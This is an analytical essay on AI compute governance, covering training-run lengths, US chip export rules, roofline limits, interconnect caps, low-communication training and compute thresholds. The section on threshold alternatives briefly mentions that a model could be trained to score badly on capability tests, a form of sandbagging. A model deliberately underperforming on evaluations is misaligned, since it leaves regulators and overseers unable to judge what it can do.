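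In *The longest training run*, written for Epoch, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the 1/g argument to AI and calculated how much the answer depends on what improves. They used growth rates from before ChatGPT: hardware performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, algorithms improved 44-fold over seven years, and budgets nearly tripled each year. They added the last row of this table in May 2026.

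| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| All of these, with new chips joining during the run | 10.2 months |

Budgets make a large difference in the third row only because the developer has to spend all the money at the start. If new money can buy more chips during the run, the developer has no reason to wait for it before starting. When hardware improves, budgets grow, and chips can be added during the run, the limit returns to 3.6 years.

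A later update by Epoch AI leaves out budgets because engineers can, with some effort, add chips partway through a run. Assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The limit is a few months longer, at 11 months, for a company at the American limit, which gains nothing from better hardware.

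Sevilla and colleagues also assume that developers buy their chips. A developer who rents has a reason to wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a very large number of chips for a few weeks. The 12-million-TPP limit blocks this plan, so it hurts renters more than the comparison of run lengths suggests.

### How long developers actually train

In 2023, students working with Epoch researchers checked the model against real training runs. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* started with 746 runs, but only 95 had usable data, mostly because developers rarely publish how long training took. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That ruled out the tightest limit, which was 5.4 months at the time, but none of the others.

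The students were more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen their run lengths. The average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old, which roughly doubled the cost of each operation. Among runs from the same year, the longer ones did not generally use worse hardware, though they would have if developers had traded hardware quality against run length. Members of EleutherAI, an open research community, told the students that hardware and software progress is too hard to predict to plan around.

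Someone from Epoch replied that companies mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected the practical limit to be about a year. This seems only partly right to me, because the optimum in the two-year example is flat. A company that trains for eighteen months loses little effective compute, but it loses eighteen months of sales.

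Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. The developers were mostly companies with plenty of chips. A company with few chips has more reason to train for longer, but the calculation behind the 8.6-month limit gives the same best length for both. The company with the smaller cluster therefore uses proportionally less compute in total.

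### How many months the export rule costs Chinese developers

For a country's whole industry, the useful measure is how much later it reaches a given amount of compute. If its compute grows as e^(Gt) and a rule removes a share s of it, the delay is

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / G.

Suppose compute doubles every year and the rule removes a third of it. The industry then needs seven months to regain what it lost. The delay stays at seven months if growth continues at the same rate, and gets longer if the rule also slows growth.

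ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, applied this kind of measure to the November rule. Its model counts the chips available to Chinese firms in clusters of more than 2,000, including chips rented abroad, because training the most advanced models takes large clusters. Rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese AI compute in the model, but a third of the compute in these large clusters, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. For every 10% of the rented compute that the rule stops, the model estimates that China's frontier compute will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If that rate holds, stopping half the rented compute would cause a delay of more than five months, and stopping all of it would cause a delay of more than ten.

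How much the rule will stop is the largest unknown, and it accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. It depends on how many data centers the rule covers, how many licenses BIS grants and how much capacity reaches Chinese firms anyway. ChinaTalk thinks that the rule covers nearly all the visible rented compute, but it has several doubts about enforcement:

- The exception for recommender systems could become very wide. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, and BIS will decide what counts as recommending.
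- Middlemen already supply Chinese firms through the channels that the rule is meant to police.
- The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk is unsure that it will.

In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk likewise expects the effect to "come down to enforcement". Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open what happens to a center that has applied for a license but not received one by then.

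The share of rented compute is also uncertain. ChinaTalk put it at more than a third in April 2026, while its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, published the day BIS released the rule, gives two-fifths. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The delay would change with these figures, and ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are illustrative.

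Its model also measures compute, not what the resulting AI models can do. Chinese developers can make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation recovers about half of the American lead. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Halving that lead gives a figure close to the seven-month gap that Epoch finds between released models, but the Institute had little evidence from which to estimate the effect of distillation.

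### Buying time, and what the time is for

Some researchers want hardware limits because they cause delay. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss limiting the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year, so that safety research might catch up. They chose compute because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and few companies can make them, while algorithms and data are much easier to copy.

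Sastry and colleagues also describe a more flexible option, a compute reserve. Governments would buy most of the advanced chips at market prices and release them at a pace that depends on the risks. For instance, at a six-monthly review, the reserve might decide to fill only half of each order. The reserve would keep chipmakers in business, whereas a production quota would raise prices and discourage investment in factories. But it would also give a few officials power over how fast a whole technology develops, and the paper leaves open whether anyone should have that power.

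Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and propose a global "Compute Pause Button". Besides export controls and limits on production, they want tamper-proof caps on operations built into the hardware. Unlike the American rule, such a cap can't be avoided by running the chip for longer, because the chip stops once it reaches a set total. They acknowledge that the technology is not ready and that countries would have to agree on it.

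The objection is that any fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given result fall threefold each year, then 2.1 years after officials set a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a developer can stay within it and get a result that first took 10^26. At that rate, cutting a developer's chips to a thousandth delays a given result by only about six years. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that an expert panel regularly lower the threshold, using tests of what models can do with less compute. Sastry and colleagues add that hardware also gets cheaper, and that a limit gives the countries it affects a reason to build their own chips.

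How damaging this is depends partly on where the new algorithms come from. Researchers need compute to try out ideas, and Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that compute drives much of the progress in algorithms. If so, a worldwide limit could slow that progress too, which would make the delay longer than the formula gives. A limit on one country's companies has much less of this effect, because they can read about methods that others developed on larger machines.

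Progress in algorithms matters less if the aim is only to stay ahead. Sastry and colleagues point out that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will come from the few developers with the most chips. If the aim is to prepare for a capability that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, whether a delay of six months or six years is worthwhile depends on what people would do with the time, which can't be determined from calculations about chips.

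### What 2027 could show

If leading developers begin to train for much longer than a year, either algorithms are improving more slowly or developers can adopt improvements during a run. In both cases, a slow cluster would be less of a handicap than the 1/g argument implies. If run lengths level off at about nine months, that would support the argument, although companies may stop there because they want to release a product.

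Developers with limited hardware provide more direct evidence. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. The Business Times quotes a person with knowledge of its operations as saying that the company expects the time between its major models to grow from about six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to that computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president has also told analysts that training will slow. Companies under a new restriction may have reasons to overstate or understate its effects, so the release dates will be more informative than the forecasts.

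DeepSeek is reportedly training its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips (Hindustan Times, *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). A strong V5 could mean that a small amount of compute is enough, or that limits on American chips no longer limit China's total compute, since Huawei says it can link hundreds of thousands of its own chips. To tell which, outsiders would need to know roughly how many operations DeepSeek used and how long the run took. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

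Slower releases will be hard to interpret because American companies tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. One of The Business Times's sources attributed the delay partly to those defenses and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defenses mainly affect the further training used for intermediate releases, while the loss of rented chips affects the large initial runs used for flagship models. If he is right, a chip shortage should lengthen the gaps between new flagships, even at companies that keep releasing improved versions of their old ones.

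## Which programs a hardware limit slows

Halving a chip's arithmetic speed doubles the running time only of programs that spend nearly all their time on arithmetic. The training times for a company at the American limit are based on arithmetic speed alone, which is roughly right for training. Many other programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from another chip, so a cap on arithmetic hardly slows them, though a cap on data movement may slow them a great deal.

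### Three speeds in one machine

An AI chip is limited by how many operations per second its arithmetic units can perform, by its memory bandwidth, and by the speed of its links to other chips, also called interconnects. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data per second that the chip can move between its arithmetic units and the memory chips beside them. Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and moves 4.8 terabytes per second to and from memory, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Its links carry 900 gigabytes per second, less than a fifth of its memory bandwidth.

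A well-written program keeps all three busy at once, so the slowest of them sets the running time:

T ≥ max(operations / arithmetic speed, bytes from memory / memory bandwidth, bytes exchanged / link speed)

Suppose a program needs 10 seconds of arithmetic, 6 seconds of memory traffic and 4 seconds of traffic between chips. If all three overlap completely, the program takes 10 seconds. Halving the link speed raises the 4 seconds to 8, so the program still takes 10 seconds. Halving the memory bandwidth instead raises the 6 seconds to 12, so the program takes 12 seconds. Halving only the arithmetic speed makes it take 20.

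### The roofline

For a single chip, engineers usually write this as a formula for speed, called the roofline because its graph rises in a slope and then runs flat:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × operations per byte)

The last term is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. On an H200, the slope meets the flat part at 989.5 / 4.8, or about 206 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits a program's speed below that figure, and arithmetic throughput limits it above.

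Take a language model with 30 billion weights of 16 bits each, 60 gigabytes in all, that answers one user. To produce a token, the chip reads every weight once and does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is two operations for two bytes, or one operation per byte, so

attainable FLOP/s = min(989.5 × 10^12, 4.8 × 10^12 × 1) = 4.8 × 10^12,

about 0.5% of the peak. The chip produces at most 80 tokens per second, because it can read 60 gigabytes only 80 times in a second. Its arithmetic units could keep up with 16,500. If a regulator cut the chip's arithmetic speed to a tenth, this user would notice nothing.

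In training, the chip reads a weight and then uses it for thousands of tokens. Suppose it multiplies a square table of d × d weights by the numbers for n tokens. That takes 2nd² operations. The chip reads d² weights and nd inputs and writes nd outputs, at two bytes each, which gives

operations per byte = 2nd² / (2d² + 4nd) = nd / (d + 2n).

The table works this out for d = 8,192, a typical width for a large model.

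| Tokens handled together | Operations per byte | Attainable trillions of FLOP/s on an H200 | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 15.9 | 77 | 8% |
| 64 | 63 | 302 | 31% |
| 256 | 241 | 989.5 | 100% |
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 989.5 | 100% |

Real programs fall short of these ceilings but follow the same pattern. Arithmetic speed limits large-batch training, and memory speed limits writing a single answer. A busy service lies in between, because it can produce tokens for many users each time it reads the weights. It gains less than the table suggests, since the chip also has to read separate stored data for each conversation. Reading a long question is more like training, because the model can process all of the question's tokens together. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a system that uses different chips for reading questions and writing answers.

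How much a hardware limit slows a program also depends on the algorithm. In 2019 researchers at Rice University trained a product-recommendation network by calculating only the few units likely to respond to each example. With this method, an ordinary 44-core processor trained the network 3.5 times as fast as a V100, then a leading AI chip. The method works only where few units respond and has not spread widely, so it is a weak reason to expect ordinary processors to replace AI chips.

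### What the American chip limits slowed

The American limits on single chips have changed several times since 2022, and each version constrained a different speed. The next table lists the main Nvidia chips involved. The H200's arithmetic and memory figures come from Introl, and the others are commonly reported specifications. The last column applies the roofline to the 30-billion-weight model with one user.

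| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic, trillions per second | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Links, GB/s | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | 33 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | 33 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | 56 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | 56 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | 67 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | 80 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first version of the rule, covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its total processing performance (TPP), as BIS now calls it, had to reach 4,800, which at 16 bits means 300 trillion operations per second. Its links to other chips also had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. That figure excluded traffic with working memory, so the rule did not limit memory bandwidth. The rule used the highest speeds in the manufacturer's brochure, regardless of the speed a program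 reached.

In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told exporters that BIS had based the limits on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI. The same rule restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems that can perform at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits within a given physical volume.

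The A100 was just above the arithmetic limit, at 4,992, and exactly at the link limit. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which kept the arithmetic and memory bandwidth of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A model that fits on one chip runs just as fast on an H800 as on an H100. How much a program spread over many chips slows down depends on how much data the chips exchange. An H800's links take 2.25 times as long as an H100's to carry the same data. A program that does 10 seconds of arithmetic while transferring data still takes 10 seconds if its transfers go from 4 seconds to 9, but it takes 18 if they go from 8 seconds to 18.

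DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per token for each of the 37 billion weights that the model uses at a time. That is roughly 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak over the hours DeepSeek reported, not far below the 40% reasonable for an ordinary cluster. The 35% somewhat overstates how efficiently the H800s ran, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits. Its engineers also had to arrange the program so that the chips exchanged data while they calculated. The H800's slower links therefore made large training runs harder to program but did not prevent them.

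In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition on links. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old paragraph with two simpler ones, based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS wanted to cover chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The A800 and H800 now needed a license because of their arithmetic speed alone. The stricter class starts at a TPP of 4,800. BIS also created a lower class for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

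Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its performance density about 2.9, so it was outside both classes. It does arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed, so training on large batches would take nearly seven times as long on the same number of chips. But its memory is faster than the H100's, so it produces about 19% more tokens per second for a single user. The 2023 limits therefore slowed training much more than the use of finished models.

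In December 2024 BIS then put export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors use. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed also needed an export license. By July it had said it would grant licenses.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set the official criteria. An exporter can have an application judged on its merits, instead of facing a presumption of denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The total TPP of a product exported to China may be at most half the total shipped to American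 customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. The exporter must report the chip's link speed, but the policy doesn't cap it.

In 2022 a chip was exempt if either its arithmetic or its links were slow enough. The 2026 criteria require a chip to stay below ceilings on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The arithmetic ceiling, a TPP of 21,000, is about 1,310 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Dividing that by the bandwidth ceiling of 6.5 terabytes per second gives 202 operations per byte, almost the same ratio as the H200's. The H200 has 44% of the arithmetic speed and 60% of the memory bandwidth of the newer B200, which exceeds both ceilings. It is therefore slower than the B200 at both training and writing answers, but the gap is larger in training.

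The November 2026 limit on rented chips is based only on total processing performance (TPP). A data center with 758 H200s therefore counts the same as one with 758 H100s, although the H200s can generate a single answer 43% faster.

### A proposal to slow the links between groups of chips

A limit could also work the other way, slowing large training runs while leaving finished models fast. In 2024 a team at RAND, an American research institute, proposed restricting how chips connect to each other. Under this proposal, called Fixed Set, a small group of chips would have fast links inside the group but only slow links to chips outside it. Each group could run a model for customers, but a developer who wanted thousands of groups to train one model would have to send the updates through the slow links.

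An interconnect limit relies on training needing far more traffic than answering questions. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own examples and then shares its gradient, which has one number for every weight. At two bytes per number, the group sends and receives 1.342 terabytes each at every update. If an update takes ten seconds, the traffic averages about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips that only answers questions receives and sends text, which at two bytes per token comes to 1.4 megabytes per second, even if each chip handles 10,000 tokens per second. Training therefore needs over a hundred thousand times as much traffic.

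Sarbakysh and Moskvin also ran a small test on two computers with two A100s each. Training language models across both computers moved 2 to 3 gigabytes between them every second. Answering questions in text took about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images took up to 700 kilobytes per second at peak, and generating video took less because the chips calculated for longer between transfers. They concluded that a cap of one megabyte per second would separate training models from running them on their equipment. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception for loading. At one megabyte per second, even the 30-billion-weight model, at 60 gigabytes, would take about 17 hours to load.

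The test used only four chips, which is a very small sample. The models were small enough for one or two chips, while companies spread large models over dozens or hundreds. The test also left out research experiments and scientific programs such as weather simulations, which may need fast links for harmless reasons. Its monitoring software ran on the user's computers, so the user could falsify the reports. RAND's idea avoids that weakness by building the restriction into the hardware, but it can't have any effect until manufacturers design and sell new chips.

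Small groups of chips can still train models. Seventy-two H100s running at 40% of their peak perform about 9 × 10^23 operations in a year and would take 11 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25. As models grow, running them requires larger and faster groups, which can also do more training. Some kinds of training also need little traffic between groups. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use, and fine-tuning may change only a small share of the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap on links would stop either.

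They also consider the objection that a developer could accept slow links and train for longer. On this view, slow links change only a program's speed. They answer that a sensible cap would slow training by a factor of about 100, so a three-month run would take 25 years. By then, better methods would have made its result worthless.

### Do slow links still prevent large runs?

A cap on links is less effective if training needs fewer exchanges. Researchers have worked for years to reduce these exchanges, mainly so that organizations without one big data center can combine computers in different places. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own data for perhaps several hundred updates. The groups then average the changes in their weights since the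 last exchange, and all continue from the combined result.

The method lets the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them can lose part of what each has learned, so the developer may need more data or have to accept a slightly worse model. Each group also has to hold a complete copy of the model. Updates within each group still happen in sequence, so the limits that sequential updates impose still apply.

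The saving in traffic is easy to calculate. Let c be the time the chips need to compute one update, x the time of one exchange, and H the number of updates between exchanges. If the chips wait during the exchange, the average time per update is

c + x / H.

For the 671-billion-weight model, c is 10 seconds and each exchange moves 1.342 terabytes in each direction.

| Link speed between groups | Average time per update, exchanging every time | Average time per update, exchanging every 500 updates |
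|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte per second | 11.3 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 22.5 minutes | 12.7 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 15.5 days | 45 minutes |

At a gigabyte per second, which is a good connection between cities, a run that would otherwise be impractically slow takes only about a quarter longer than on fast links if it exchanges data infrequently. At a megabyte per second, it is still 270 times slower than on fast links, so a run of 100,000 updates takes eight and a half years instead of twelve days. Ordinary slow links therefore no longer rule out large runs, but a very strict cap on link speed still would, unless the amount of data per exchange also falls sharply. Several groups are working on reducing that amount.

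Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the method on their four chips. With an exchange every 500 updates, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining exchanges ran at 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which was still clearly distinguishable from ordinary use.

The largest published training runs over the internet are far smaller than those of the leading companies. In 2024, Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The company reported that the chips spent 83% of their time computing, and 96% when all the machines were in the United States. Contributors in many places trained Covenant-72B, which was released in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8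 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Its developers describe it as competitive with models trained in one place with similar compute, which suggests a modest loss of quality, though they are judging their own work.

Covenant-72B used about an eightieth of the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model and a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. It would have needed about twenty times as much compute to reach the European threshold. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from slow links, because these groups also have much less money and far fewer chips. Distance alone is not the obstacle, since Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, exchanging updates in the ordinary way over its own fast network.

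### Counting data movement as well as arithmetic

If programs depend on three speeds, a rule that measures only one of them will misjudge some chips. The 2023 US executive order measured two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the order's reporting duty for large clusters covered only those with both networking above 100 gigabits per second and a computing speed of 10^20 operations per second, so a cluster of the same size with slower networking was exempt.

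Some researchers in compute governance want to track memory, links and actual use for each type of chip, along with whatever currently limits that type. They argue that chips are becoming less alike, so one trend line for FLOP/s no longer describes them all. A GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips, while some newer designs keep them on the processor itself. One such chip, from Groq, has no high-bandwidth memory, yet it moves about 150 terabytes of data per second, over thirty times as much as an H200. It can hold very little data, however, so a large model has to be spread over many of these chips, and the links between them matter more.

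Ansari reports that an H100 already has built-in counters for arithmetic, memory accesses and traffic over its links. Classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from similar measurements on a research cluster, including power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them on programs that a user has tried to disguise. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for enforcement against a determined opponent, because engineers built them to find faults and firmware can access them. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, which would take another four years to become widespread.

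Another criticism is that officials cannot compare two chips using a longer list of measurements. One engineer proposes counting bits of information instead of operations. Each operation would be measured by how much it reduces uncertainty about its result, so multiplying by a number already known to be zero would count as zero, and 4-bit and 64-bit chips would share one scale. But the amount of information depends on the data a program handles, and an export official has to classify a chip before anyone has run a program on it. The official could therefore use only the maximum the hardware allows, which is again a peak figure.

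Every added measure also makes a rule harder to follow. After the 2022 rule, one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that smaller companies would stop lawful exports to be safe. BIS disagreed, but in 2023 it simplified the calculations for chips in the same revision that dropped link speed as a measure.

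## Whether training operations track what a model can do

A slow cluster and a fast one that run the same training program perform the same number of operations. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, lists this as one advantage of counting FLOP, because officials do not need to know which chips a developer used. An operation threshold therefore leaves out speed by design, and it also leaves out depth. It makes sense only if the number of operations predicts what the finished model can do, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

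Hardware still has a small effect on the total number of operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to run the model and four to calculate how to adjust its weights. Recomputing intermediate results to save memory can add as many as two more. This could raise a run from 8 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.07 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25, even though it produces the same weights. Hooker complains that the laws leave such details open.

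### Scaling laws

The main evidence that the total number of training operations predicts anything about a model comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. For a language model, this error is called the loss, and it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

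In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens, they found that the loss L follows

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite text, since nobody can always predict what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the published constants did not fit the data well, and their own fit gives

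L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The total compute is about 6ND, and for each total there is one split between weights and text that gives the lowest loss.

| Total FLOP | Best number of weights | Training tokens | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.91 | 6.8 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.88 | 6.6 |
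| 10^27 | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.86 | 6.4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the part of the loss above 1.82. The last column converts the loss to the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average uncertainty, so a loss of 1.91 becomes 6.8. All four rows are extrapolations because the runs used to fit the formula were smaller.

A developer who splits compute badly between model size and training data gets a weaker model. If someone spends 10^25 FLOP on a model with only 30 billion weights, the formula gives a loss of 1.95, which a well-proportioned run would reach with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Many developers choose to do this because small models are cheaper to run. DeepMind showed the effect with two models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70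 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

Regulators care about a model's abilities rather than its loss, though, and useful or dangerous abilities improve much less regularly than loss does. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a calculation right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it gets the whole calculation right 11% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 60%, and at 99%, to 90%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. For example, Pistillo and colleagues report in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Pistillo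 and colleagues reply that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend operation thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. They would use it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get official attention and closer tests, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which officials carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

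A filter has to be easy to apply early, and compute meets this requirement better than the alternatives. A developer who plans to train 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens can calculate beforehand that the run will take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and can secure its computers against theft of the weights before training starts. Afterwards, a cloud company can check the figure against the chip-hours it billed, without seeing the model or the data. Cost also rises with compute, so the rule does not affect students and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, under what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices.

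A law could rely on direct tests of a model's abilities instead of counting training operations, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can run such tests only once the model exists, so it would not know in advance whether the law covers it. Scores also change with the wording of the questions, and they rise if the test has leaked into the training data. A developer who wants to stay below a threshold could train a model to do badly on the relevant test. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly show that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better way of prompting it.

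*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that mistakes do little harm if the duty is only to register or report, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is a fair defense of a reporting rule, but a weaker defense of the European threshold, where the duties include risk mitigation and the penalties are substantial. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to examine models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

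### Hooker's objections

Hooker thinks the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. When she wrote, she headed the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. In its primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere likewise asks for thresholds that move and for clearer rules on counting compute.

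Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights, did worse than a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. Over two years, the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77%.

But the number of operations used in training depends on the amount of text as well as the number of weights. Meta trained the small Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, on some 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Hooker also cites BLOOM as a large model that lost to a small one, but although BLOOM has 176 billion weights, it was trained on so little text that it took only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The rise on the leaderboard has a similar weakness as evidence, since the first Llama model with 13 billion weights used about a ninth of the compute of the small Llama 3. Falcon is a better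 example because, by the usual estimate, it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the small Llama 3 that beat it.

Heim and Koessler answer that better methods arrive gradually and are not a way of dodging the threshold. With the methods available at a given time, a developer who cuts compute to get under the threshold also gets a weaker model. A test score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can lower it without making the model less capable. This reply addresses the concern about deliberate evasion, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know what a model just under the threshold can do three years later.

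Hooker's complaint about counting is harder to dismiss. Many large models now consist of "experts", groups of weights of which only a few work on any one token. She asks whether a developer should count the operations of all the experts or only of the active ones, and she recommends including everything. For DeepSeek's V3, the answer decides the matter. The total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, counts only the active weights. Counting all 671 billion weights over the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives

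6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25,

or six times the threshold. A plain reading of "computation used for its training" favors the lower figure, because idle experts perform no operations.

She also shows that developers can game thresholds set for particular kinds of model. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequences such as DNA. A developer could avoid it by keeping such data just under half of the training total. One biology model had already exceeded the threshold sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that compute thresholds suit biology, where scaling laws are less well established and useful models need about a hundredth of the compute of general ones.

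### Distillation and reasoning training

The loss formula describes a model that learns from ordinary text, but developers increasingly train models in other ways. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next, but a teacher can supply a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so the student learns more from the same sentence. If the teacher's developer does not share these probabilities, the student can still learn from the teacher's written answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute.

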